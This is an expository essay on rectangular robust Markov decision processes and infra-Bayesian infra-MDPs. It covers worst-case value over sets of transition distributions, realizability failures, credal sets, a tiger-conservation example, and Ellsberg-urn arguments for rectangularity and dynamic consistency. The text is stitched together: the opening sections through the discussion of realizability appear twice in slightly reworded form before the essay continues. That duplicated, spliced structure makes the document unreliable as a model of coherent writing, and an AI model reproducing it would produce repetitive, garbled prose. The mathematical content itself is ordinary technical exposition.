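# Rectangular robust Markov decision processes and infra-MDPs compared

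## What are robust MDPs and infra-MDPs?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan maintenance, stock and routes, and much of the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from the rewards or losses their actions bring) is based on them. An MDP requires an exact probability for every possible next step. Two groups of researchers have found this requirement too strong. Both replace the MDP's single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judge a plan by how it performs under the worst one.

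Operations researchers developed the robust MDP because they estimate probabilities from data, and those estimates contain errors. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel arrived at the nearly identical infra-MDP through a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism. They were concerned that the real world is too complicated for any agent living in it to include among its hypotheses.

### Markov decision processes

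An MDP has a set of states S and a set of actions A. In *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01* (Van Roy, 2025), the agent observes the current state s at each time step and applies an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each step also brings a reward or a loss, which differ only in sign, so an author can use either.

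Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and each week its owner either runs it as it is or services it first. Without servicing, a working machine breaks by the next week with some probability, say 0.12. Servicing lowers that probability but costs money. The remaining parts of the model are the cost of a breakdown and what it takes to repair a broken machine.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use the whole record of past states and actions, a Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. For example, "service the machine whenever it works" is stationary, while "service it every third week" is Markov but not stationary because it depends on which week it is. Policies of each kind can be deterministic or pick actions at random with stated probabilities.

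If the process never ends, the total loss may be infinite under every policy, so it can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. The usual remedy is to multiply a loss t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a loss ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as the same loss now. Brittany Gelb points out in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* that γ both keeps the total finite and sets how far-sighted the agent is. She also multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, so that the total loss never exceeds 1 if no single loss does.

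A policy and a set of transition probabilities determine a probability distribution over whole histories, and so an expected total loss. An optimal policy minimizes this expected loss. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one stationary policy is optimal.

### Robust MDPs

All of this takes the 0.12 for granted. Suppose the owner got it from a logbook that shows 6 breakdowns in 50 weeks. The estimate is then 6/50, but a true probability of 0.08 or of 0.2 would not make that logbook surprising either. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, keep every distribution that accounts for the data well enough. In their likelihood model, the set for a given state and action contains each distribution p that satisfies

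D(f ‖ p) = Σ_j f(j) log( f(j) / p(j) ) ≤ β

where f(j) is the observed frequency of next state j. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p matches the frequencies exactly and grows as p explains them worse. The bound β depends on how confident the modeller wants to be that the set contains the truth. For the logbook, the conventional 95 per cent level admits any breakdown probability from about 0.05 to about 0.23.

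That is a wide range, and an owner who optimises using only 0.12 ignores it. This matters because optimal policies are often very sensitive to the probabilities, as Nilim and El Ghaoui observe at the start of their work. Iyengar (2002) gives the same reason for his work in *Robust dynamic programming*, where he notes that a policy that is optimal for the estimate can do much worse in the system that produced the data.

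In 1973, Satia and Lave let the transition probabilities range over a polytope, a region with flat faces, and several authors followed them in the 1990s. Iyengar objected that this earlier work gave no way to construct the polytope from data, and that solving the resulting problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui added that polytopes, especially simple intervals, can represent statistical error badly and lead to overcautious policies. They also considered the Bayesian alternative, a probability distribution over the possible transition matrices, but judged it hard to apply because it requires complete knowledge of that distribution.

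These two groups began the modern theory independently, circulating technical reports in 2002 and publishing journal versions in 2005. Iyengar acknowledges that the other group developed the efficient algorithms first, but claims credit for proving that the recursion behind them computes the worst case.

His definition runs as follows. For each state s and action a there is a set P(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state. (He allows the sets to change with time, which matters little here.) When the agent takes action a in state s, some member of P(s, a) governs what happens next, and the model leaves open which. A policy π therefore no longer determines one distribution over histories. It determines a collection of them, 𝒯(π), with one distribution for each way of picking members from the sets as the process goes along. The value of the policy is the worst expectation in the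 collection:

V(π) = min over P in 𝒯(π) of E_P[total reward]

The agent looks for the policy that maximises V(π), and the maximum is called the maximin value. (With infinite sets a minimum may not exist, and Iyengar writes infimum and supremum.) If losses replace rewards, the agent minimises the maximum expected loss, and the resulting minimax value is the maximin value with its sign reversed.

Iyengar describes this as a contest in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the distribution that gives the lowest expected reward. Most authors call the adversary Nature. The adversary is a device for computing a lower bound, so using it doesn't require believing that the weather or the machine is malicious. The expected reward is at least V(π) under every distribution in 𝒯(π). Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, which replaces the minimum with a maximum,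 and the policy's true expected reward lies between the two. Both bounds are guaranteed only if the sets contain the true distribution. If the machine's real breakdown probability is 0.3, an owner who assumed a range from 0.05 to 0.23 has no guarantee.

The definition of 𝒯(π) also assumes that nature's choice at one point does not restrict its choices at any other. This condition is called rectangularity, and all of Iyengar's main results depend on it.

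### Infra-Bayesianism and the problem of realizability

Estimation error is a problem when a learner has the right kind of model but too little data. Kosoy and Appel started from the case where all of the learner's models are wrong, which more data cannot fix.

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of the environment, and a prior that assigns each one a probability. As it observes the environment, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted what it saw. The theory of such learners mostly assumes realizability, which means that the true environment exactly matches one of the hypotheses and that the prior gives this hypothesis a probability above zero. Under that assumption, the learner's predictions about what it will see while following its policy converge to the truth.

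Without it they may not. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, also by Gelb, describes a learner who assumes that coin flips are independent and have an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the learner predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any biased coin can do. If the flips instead come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the prediction never settles. At the end of each long block, the learner gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next block, which is twice as long, contains only the other side. The predicted probability of heads therefore keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

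A learner with a rich class of hypotheses can still do badly in an environment outside that class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one of which always incurs a higher loss. Its hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each observation is random, with probabilities that depend only on the latest action. The agent plays the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better action when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern almost certainly breaks soon, so the policy loses almost nothing and counts as having learned the whole class. In a world where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever. Adding alternating worlds to the class doesn't solve the problem, because a similar policy can use another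 orderly sequence, such as one with a special symbol at every square-free position. The policy looks contrived, as the post notes, but someone who wants a proof of good behaviour can't rule it out by calling it unlikely.

Gelb says that for an agent in the real world, the truth always lies outside the hypothesis class. The world is much more complex than anything the agent can compute with. It also contains the agent, which can't hold a perfect model of something that includes itself. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses are simple enough to compute.

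A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner doesn't always need to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function labels each graph with the size of either its largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to each other) or its largest independent set (a set with no two points connected). Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function computes by asking for the label of a fully connected graph on n points. The label is n if the function computes clique size and 1 if it computes independent set size. A reply accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. Escaping the problem would require a class that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right to me for open-ended agents, though it is a judgement of plausibility and not a theorem.

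## What are robust MDPs and infra-MDPs?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly by chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan maintenance, stock and routes, and much of the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from the rewards or losses their actions bring) is built on them. An MDP requires an exact probability for every possible next step. Two groups of researchers have found this requirement too strong. Their models, robust MDPs and infra-MDPs, both replace the MDP's single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judge a plan by how it performs under the worst one in the set.

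Operations researchers developed the robust MDP because they estimate probabilities from data, and those estimates contain errors. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel arrived at the infra-MDP, which is nearly the same object, through infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning. They worried that the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses of any agent that lives in it.

### Markov decision processes

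An MDP has a set of states S and a set of actions A. In the setup of *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01* (Van Roy, 2025), the agent observes the current state s at each time step and applies an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step also brings a reward or a loss, which differ only in sign.

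Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Each week its owner either runs it as it is or services it first. If the owner just runs it, a working machine breaks by the next week with some probability, say 0.12. Servicing lowers that probability but costs money. The cost of a breakdown and the probability that a repair succeeds complete the model.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use all past states and actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. "Service the machine whenever it works" is stationary, while "service it every third week" is Markov but not stationary, because the action depends on the week. Policies of each kind can be deterministic or can pick actions at random with stated probabilities.

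If the process never ends, the losses may add up to infinity under every policy, and then we can't use the total to tell a good policy from a bad one. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a loss t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a loss ten weeks away counts for about 35 per cent of the same loss today. Brittany Gelb, who wrote the current introductory sequence on infra-Bayesianism, notes in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* that discounting keeps the total finite and sets how far-sighted the agent is. She also scales the sum so that the total loss never exceeds 1.

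A policy and the transition probabilities together determine a probability distribution over whole histories, and therefore an expected total loss. An optimal policy minimizes this expected loss. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal stationary policy.

### Robust MDPs

All of this takes the 0.12 for granted. Suppose the owner got it from a logbook that shows 6 breakdowns in 50 weeks. The estimate is then 6/50, but a true probability of 0.08 or of 0.2 would not make that logbook very surprising either. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, keep every distribution that accounts for the data well enough. In their likelihood model, the set for a given state and action contains each distribution p that satisfies

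D(f ‖ p) = Σ_j f(j) log( f(j) / p(j) ) ≤ β

where f(j) is the observed frequency of next state j. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p matches the frequencies exactly and grows as p explains them worse. The bound β depends on how confident the modeller wants to be that the set contains the truth. For the logbook, the conventional 95 per cent level admits any breakdown probability from about 0.05 to about 0.23.

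That is a wide range, and an owner who optimises using only 0.12 ignores it. Nilim and El Ghaoui start from the observation that optimal policies are often very sensitive to the probabilities. Iyengar (2002) gives the same reason for his work in *Robust dynamic programming*, noting that a policy that is optimal for the estimate can do much worse in the system that produced the data.

In 1973 Satia and Lave let the transition probabilities range over a polytope, a region with flat faces, and other authors followed them in the 1990s. Iyengar objects that this earlier work gave no way to construct the polytope, and that solving the resulting problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. Nilim and El Ghaoui add that polytopes, especially intervals, can represent statistical error badly and lead to overcautious policies. They also considered the Bayesian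 alternative, a probability distribution over the possible transition matrices, and judged it hard to apply because it requires complete knowledge of that distribution.

The modern theory began with these two groups, who circulated technical reports in 2002 and published journal versions in 2005. Iyengar credits the other two with developing the efficient algorithms first, but claims credit for proving that the recursion behind those algorithms computes the worst case.

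His definition runs as follows. For each state s and action a there is a set P(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state. When the agent takes action a in state s, some member of P(s, a) governs what happens next, and the model leaves open which. A policy π therefore no longer determines one distribution over histories. It determines a collection of them, 𝒯(π), with one distribution for each way of picking members from the sets as the process goes along. The value of the policy is the worst expectation in the collection:

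V(π) = min over P in 𝒯(π) of E_P[total reward]

The agent looks for the policy with the largest V(π), which is called the maximin value. (A minimum may not exist when the sets are infinite, and Iyengar writes infimum and supremum instead.) With losses instead of rewards, the agent minimises the maximum expected loss, and the result is called the minimax value.

Iyengar describes this as a contest in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, usually called Nature, sees it and picks the distribution that minimizes the expected reward. The adversary is only a device for computing a lower bound: the expected reward is at least V(π) under every distribution in 𝒯(π). Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, with a maximum in place of the minimum, and the policy's true expected reward lies between the two. These bounds are guaranteed only if 𝒯(π) contains the true distribution. If the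 machine's real breakdown probability is 0.3, the owner who assumed a range from 0.05 to 0.23 has no guarantee.

The definition of 𝒯(π) also assumes rectangularity, which means that nature's choice at one point does not restrict its choices at any other. Iyengar's main results depend on this assumption.

### Infra-Bayesianism and the problem of realizability

Estimation error is a problem for a learner with the right kind of model but too little data. Kosoy and Appel started from the case where all of the learner's models are wrong, which more data does not fix.

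A Bayesian learner begins with a class of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of the environment, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. As observations come in, the learner shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them better. The theory of such learners mostly assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Under that assumption, the learner's predictions about what it will see while following its policy converge to the true probabilities.

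Without it they may not. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner who watches coin flips and assumes they are independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the learner predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. When the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any biased coin can do. If the flips instead come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the prediction swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each long block, the learner gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that just came up, and that side does not appear at all in the next block, which is twice as long.

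A learner can do well in every environment in a rich class and still do badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one of which always incurs a higher loss. Its hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which each observation is random, with probabilities that depend only on the latest action. The agent's policy is to play the worse action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the better action when the pattern breaks. In any bandit, chance soon breaks the pattern, so the policy loses almost nothing and counts as having learned the whole class. In an environment that really does alternate, the agent plays the worse action forever. Adding alternating environments to the class doesn't solve the problem, because a similar policy can use another orderly sequence,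 such as one with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. The policy looks contrived, as the post's author admits, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it when the aim is to prove good behaviour.

According to Gelb, the truth will practically always lie outside the hypothesis class of an agent in the real world. The world is far more complex than anything the agent can compute with. It also contains the agent, which can't hold a perfect model of something that includes itself. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses have low complexity.

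A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner doesn't always need to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function labels graphs with either the size of the largest clique (a set of points that all connect to each other) or the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no connections between them). Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one the function computes by asking for the label of one fully connected graph on n points. The label is n if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. A respondent accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, because escaping the problem would require a class that people can specify, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. This argument is hard to resist for open-ended agents, though it is a judgement of plausibility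 rather than a theorem.

Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) set out infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, and Kosoy discussed it in an interview with Filan (2021). *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) describes the framework as groundwork for a theory of reinforcement learning in the non-realizable case. The notation in the original posts is now obsolete, so they direct newcomers to Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

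The solution is to allow incomplete hypotheses. In the simplest version, a hypothesis about an uncertain outcome is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A Bayesian has to choose one probability of drawing red, perhaps 1/2 by symmetry, whereas the credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. If someone reliable reports that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to 0.25, and the agent still has no opinion within that range. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its own boundary. Neither condition is restrictive under worst-case reasoning, because a mixture of two distributions can't give a worse expectation than the worse of the two.

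A hypothesis of this kind can state a regularity and leave everything else unspecified. Suppose that in a sequence of bits every second bit is 1, and the bits between them come from a process too complex for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent may have no hypothesis that fits. The set of all distributions that put a 1 in every second place does fit, and an agent can write it down and act on it. The true environment only has to fall inside one of the hypotheses, rather than equal one. The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, so it still has many hypotheses to choose among and can learn that a more informative one holds. *Performance guarantees* calls the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though the theory may well bring the goal closer.

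### Infra-MDPs

An infra-MDP uses hypotheses of this kind to describe an environment with observable states. The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the version with losses, which it calls a crisp supra-MDP. This is a tuple (S, s₀, A, T, L, γ) of states, a starting state, actions, a transition map, a loss L(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor. It differs from an ordinary MDP only in the transition map, because T(s, a) is a credal set of probability distributions over the next state instead of a single distribution. The environment satisfies the model if, at every step, the next state comes from some distribution in T(s, a). The agent knows the current state and tries to keep its worst-case discounted total loss low.

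"Infra" comes from "infimum" and is used with rewards, where the worst case is the smallest expectation, while "supra" comes from "supremum" and is used with losses, where the worst case is the largest. An infra-MDP with rewards and a supra-MDP with losses are the same model with the sign reversed. "Crisp" means that the sets are ordinary credal sets. Infra-Bayesianism also has more general objects whose members need not be full probability distributions.

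Infra-Bayesian texts often call Nature Murphy, after Murphy's law, and they make its side of the contest explicit with the notion of a copolicy. A policy tells the agent what to do after each history. A copolicy σ tells Nature which distribution to use after each history h and action a, subject to the rule

σ(h, a) ∈ T(s, a), where s is the last state in h

A copolicy maps each history and action a to a member of T(s, a), where s is the latest state in the history (or s₀, if nothing has happened yet). An ordinary MDP has exactly one copolicy, because each T(s, a) has a single member. An infra-MDP usually has infinitely many. The permitted set depends only on the current state and action, but the choice from it may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an environment that satisfies an infra-MDP need not be Markov. This suits the original motive, because the agent doesn't have to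 model whatever complicated process drives the choice within the sets.

### The tiger model

A small example from the infra-Bayesian literature is about a local population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either extant or extinct, and it starts out extant. Each year a conservation group, which knows the state, either manages the population with anti-poaching measures or does nothing and spends its resources elsewhere.

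When poaching is low, the population behaves fairly predictably, and the group can put a single figure on the risk of extinction. When poaching is high, the risk depends heavily on how well the core subpopulations connect with one another. That is hard to estimate directly, and it shifts with things like the abundance of prey. The group's best estimate is a yearly extinction probability of 0.2 if connectivity is 25 per cent and 0.08 if it is 50 per cent. It thinks the truth lies somewhere between and has no grounds for a distribution over the range. The transition map is then:

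| Current state | Action | Extinct next year | Extant next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extant | Manage | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Extant | Do nothing | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.92 |
| Extinct | Either | 1 | 0 |

The two ranges in the middle row are linked because each pair of probabilities must sum to 1. Together they define the model's only credal set with more than one member. A copolicy selects a member of this set for each year in which the group does nothing. The extinction probability may be 0.08 every time, alternate between 0.08 and 0.2, or move to 0.2 after three years without management. Over ten years of doing nothing, the tigers' chance of survival is therefore between about 0.11 and 0.43, compared with about 0.54 under constant management. But management costs money, and comparing the two actions also requires a loss function and a discount factor.

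## What is rectangularity, and why did economists introduce it?

In the tiger model, rectangularity lets Nature pick a new extinction probability every year. Iyengar took the idea and the word from economics. Economists needed the condition because an agent that judges plans by their worst case can choose a plan, receive news it knew might come, and then want to drop the plan.

### Choosing with more than one prior

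The economic theory goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportion. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and the bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A to urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A must think black has a probability below 1/2 in urn B. By the same argument, they must think red has a probability below 1/2 in urn B, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

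Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one prior. They keep a set of priors instead and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set has members on both sides of 1/2, both bets on urn B are worth less than a bet on urn A. In general, the value of an act f is

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

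An act is a function that gives an outcome for each state of the world. An agent with utility function u chooses the act whose minimum expected utility, over the probability distributions in a credal set C, is highest. This is the maximin rule of robust MDPs, applied to a single decision.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which separate it from ordinary expected utility. Under the classical independence axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h, where a mixture is a lottery between acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion, which means that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. With urn B, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose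 between betting on red and betting on black wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn holds, and neither bet alone offers that guarantee. They prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the formula above represents them for some u and C. The set C is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

The theorem covers one choice at one time. Epstein and Schneider asked in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002, published 2003) whether the theorem could be extended to choices over time while keeping the agent dynamically consistent, so that a plan it judges best at the start is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

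### What dynamic consistency requires

Epstein and Schneider fix in advance what the agent can learn and when, in a schedule called a filtration. At each time the agent knows that the true state lies in some event, and these events shrink as time passes, so the possible sequences of information form a tree. The agent has a preference ordering over plans at every point in the tree.

Their axiom of conditional preference has two parts. First, the agent's ranking of plans at any time depends only on the information it has then, so it ranks plans the same way in two states it can't tell apart. Second, the agent ignores a plan's outcomes in states it has ruled out.

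The axiom of dynamic consistency links the agent's rankings of plans at different times. Suppose that plans h and h′ have the same payoffs up to now, and that the agent will rank h′ at least as high as h next period, whatever it learns by then. The agent must then rank h′ at least as high now. If it will rank h′ strictly higher after some news to which it gives some weight, it must also rank h′ strictly higher now. The remaining axioms require the agent to have Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences at every point in the tree, keep the same attitude to pure risk throughout, and give some weight to every event.

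Epstein and Schneider give two reasons for wanting dynamic consistency. First, they want to describe agents who can't commit to a future course of action. Without dynamic consistency, a modeller also needs a theory of how such an agent settles the conflict between its earlier and later selves. Second, they want to know how to update a set of priors. With a single prior, dynamic consistency is a strong argument for Bayes' rule. Economists had proposed several rules for sets of priors without agreeing on one, and requiring dynamic consistency might single one out.

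### The Ellsberg reversal

Worst-case preferences can break the axiom in a very small example, which uses another of Ellsberg's urns. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The agent's set of priors is then

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = q, P(green) = 2/3 − q, with q anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

The agent learns whether the ball is green before it sees the colour. It has to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black or green and one that pays 1 if the ball is red or green.

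Before the news, "black or green" has probability 2/3 under every prior, because it wins whenever the ball isn't red. "Red or green" has probability 1 − q, which falls to 1/3 when there are no green balls. The agent therefore prefers "black or green".

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't green and applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. "Black or green" now wins only if the ball is black, so its worst-case probability of winning is 0. The worst case for "red or green" is 1/3, so the agent now prefers that bet. If the agent instead learns that the ball is green, both bets are certain to win. The agent therefore initially prefers "black or green" even though it knows it won't prefer that bet after learning whether the ball is green.

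This can cost the agent money. Suppose the prize is $90 and the agent starts with the bet on "red or green". It pays $10 to exchange this for "black or green", which raises its guaranteed expected winnings from $30 to $60. If the news is "not green", its guaranteed expected winnings drop to zero, and it pays another $10 to get its first bet back. If the news is "green", it wins $90 with either bet and has wasted the first $10. Whatever the colour, it ends up poorer than if it had kept its original bet. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first, or would pay not to hear the news. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, count immunity to such sure losses and a positive value for information among the reasons to want dynamic consistency.

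The preference reverses because "black or green" is a hedge. The black and green balls total 60, so the bet gains on one colour what it loses on the other. Before the news, a worst-case agent benefits from this offset because Nature can choose only one q. The news that the ball isn't green removes one side of the hedge. Under conditional preference, the agent ignores the green balls from then on, which leaves only the unknown chance of black.

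### Rectangular sets

Dynamic consistency fails here because the priors tie the probability of the news to the probabilities that follow it. Epstein and Schneider's condition removes such ties. For a set of priors 𝒫, let 𝒫_t(ω) be the set of distributions that the agent has at time t in state ω, after it has updated each prior by Bayes' rule. Let 𝒫_t⁺¹(ω) contain only the probabilities that these distributions give to the next piece of news, which Epstein and Schneider call one-step-ahead conditionals. Their Definition 3.1 calls 𝒫 rectangular if, for all t and ω,

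𝒫_t(ω) = { ∫ p_{t+1}(ω′) dm(ω′) : p_{t+1}(ω′) ∈ 𝒫_{t+1}(ω′) for every ω′, and m ∈ 𝒫_t⁺¹(ω) }

The integral is an average of later beliefs, weighted by the probabilities m of the news that leads to them. When the next piece of news can only be F or G, the right-hand side at the start consists of all the mixtures

m(F) · p( · | F) + m(G) · p′( · | G)

where m, p and p′ are any three members of 𝒫. If all three are the same prior, the mixture simply rebuilds that prior, so every set contains these. A rectangular set must also contain the mixtures of three different priors. The urn's set does not. If m comes from the prior with q = 2/3, it gives "not green" probability 1. If p comes from the prior with q = 0, it makes a ball that isn't green certainly red. Together they make red certain, and no prior in the set does that when only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

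We can see why rectangularity restores consistency by looking at a plan h that pays at the end. If the set is rectangular, its worst-case value before the news is

min over m of [ m(F) · (worst value of h after F) + m(G) · (worst value of h after G) ]

Nature can minimize separately in each branch, because its choice in one branch doesn't restrict it in the other. If the worst value of h′ is at least as high as that of h after both F and G, then its average is at least as high for every m, so the minimum over m is too. Without rectangularity, the worst-case value before the news can be higher than this formula gives. For "black or green" it is 2/3, while the formula gives 0.

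The theorem also has a converse. If an agent has multiple-priors preferences at every point in the tree, those preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if each set of priors is rectangular and the agent updates it by applying Bayes' rule prior by prior. The updating rule is therefore a consequence of the axioms, just as the ordinary Bayes' rule is for an agent with one prior. For payoffs spread over time, Epstein and Schneider's full representation theorem gives a plan the value

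V_t(h, ω) = min over m in 𝒫_t(ω) of E_m[ Σ_{τ ≥ t} β^(τ−t) u(h_τ) ]

where β is a discount factor, written γ in the MDP literature. Rectangularity lets the agent compute this value one period at a time, and the robust Bellman equation uses the same recursion.

Others had reached parts of this result. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with the observation that a rectangular set implies dynamic consistency. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, consider a firm that decides on production, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then decides on marketing without knowing the size of the market. They assign a set of probability distributions to the cost and, for each cost, another set to the market size. They build the overall set by multiplying a distribution for the cost by a distribution for the market size after each cost. With that set,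 working backwards from the last decision gives the same value as judging the whole strategy at the start by its worst case. Under rank-dependent utility, another popular alternative to expected utility, the two methods agree only if at most one stage departs from expected utility. Katsutoshi Wakai independently found a characterization similar to Epstein and Schneider's while studying the no-trade theorem, which gives conditions under which private information alone gives people no reason to trade. The word "rectangular" comes from earlier work by Chen and Epstein.

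### The rectangular hull

An agent whose set isn't rectangular can make it so by adding distributions. The rectangular hull is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, write it, for news that can be any one of the events E₁ to E_n, as

hull(C) = { Σ_i P₀(E_i) · P_i( · | E_i) : P₀, P₁, …, P_n ∈ C }

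The agent takes the probabilities of the news from one prior and its beliefs after each piece of news from others. In the urn, the probability of "not green" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red after that news. When the two can vary separately, their product, the probability of red, ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1. The hull therefore includes anything from 10 to 90 red balls, even though the agent knows there are exactly 30. The worst-case values of the two bets are now as follows.

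| Bet | Original set, before the news | After "not green" | After "green" | Hull, before the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or green | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or green | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The hull restores consistency by reversing the agent's first preference. The values after the news stay the same because the hull contains no new beliefs for that stage. Bastianello and colleagues prove that, in general, the hull is the largest set that leaves beliefs after each piece of news unchanged and gives the news only probabilities that the original set allowed. The hull drops every constraint that linked the two stages, including the one on the number of red balls.

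Epstein and Schneider present this problem in Section 4.1 of their paper. Their urn has blue balls instead of black ones, and they restrict the probability of blue to between 1/6 and 1/2, which keeps every colour possible, as their theorem requires. The effect is the same but weaker. Bastianello and colleagues calculate the values. Before the news, "blue or green" is worth 2/3 and "red or green" 1/2. After "not green", they are worth 1/3 and 2/5. Under the hull, their values before the news are 4/9 and 1/2. Epstein and Schneider find the original preference for "blue or green" intuitive and accept that the hull reverses it. They conclude that multiple priors and dynamic consistency are compatible, but that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

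They also say that consistency causes trouble in settings where the agent has a firm intuition about bets that the next piece of news won't settle. Here the next piece of news is "green" or "not green", and both bets depend on more than that. They see no trouble when an agent naturally describes its uncertainty one step at a time. One of their examples is a number that goes up or down by 1 each period, where the agent knows only that the probability of "up" lies in some interval around 1/2. If the same interval applies afresh in every period, the set is already rectangular, and the agent has no knowledge about the whole sequence to lose.

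Rectangularity also depends on the order in which news arrives. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is red. The probability of red is 1/3 under every prior, and the probability of black given that the ball isn't red ranges from 0 to 1. Multiplying these ranges gives back the original set, so the set is rectangular for this order and no reversal occurs. Ceron and Vergopoulos quote an objection by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think that a sensible theory of updating shouldn't cover only the cases where it gives the desired results and leave out those with slightly different information. The urn example supports this objection, since the same balls and bets lead to a reversal under one order but not the other.

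Epstein and Schneider answer by distinguishing the set of probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences. The hull is the second set, so it isn't meant to describe the urn. It also reflects how the agent reasons, including working backwards from later choices. An agent can coherently believe that exactly 30 balls are red and still act as if it used the hull, but this changes the meaning of the values it assigns to bets. The value of 0 for "black or green" is still a valid lower bound, because the hull contains every prior that the agent considers possible, but it is very loose, since all of those priors give the bet a value of 2/3.

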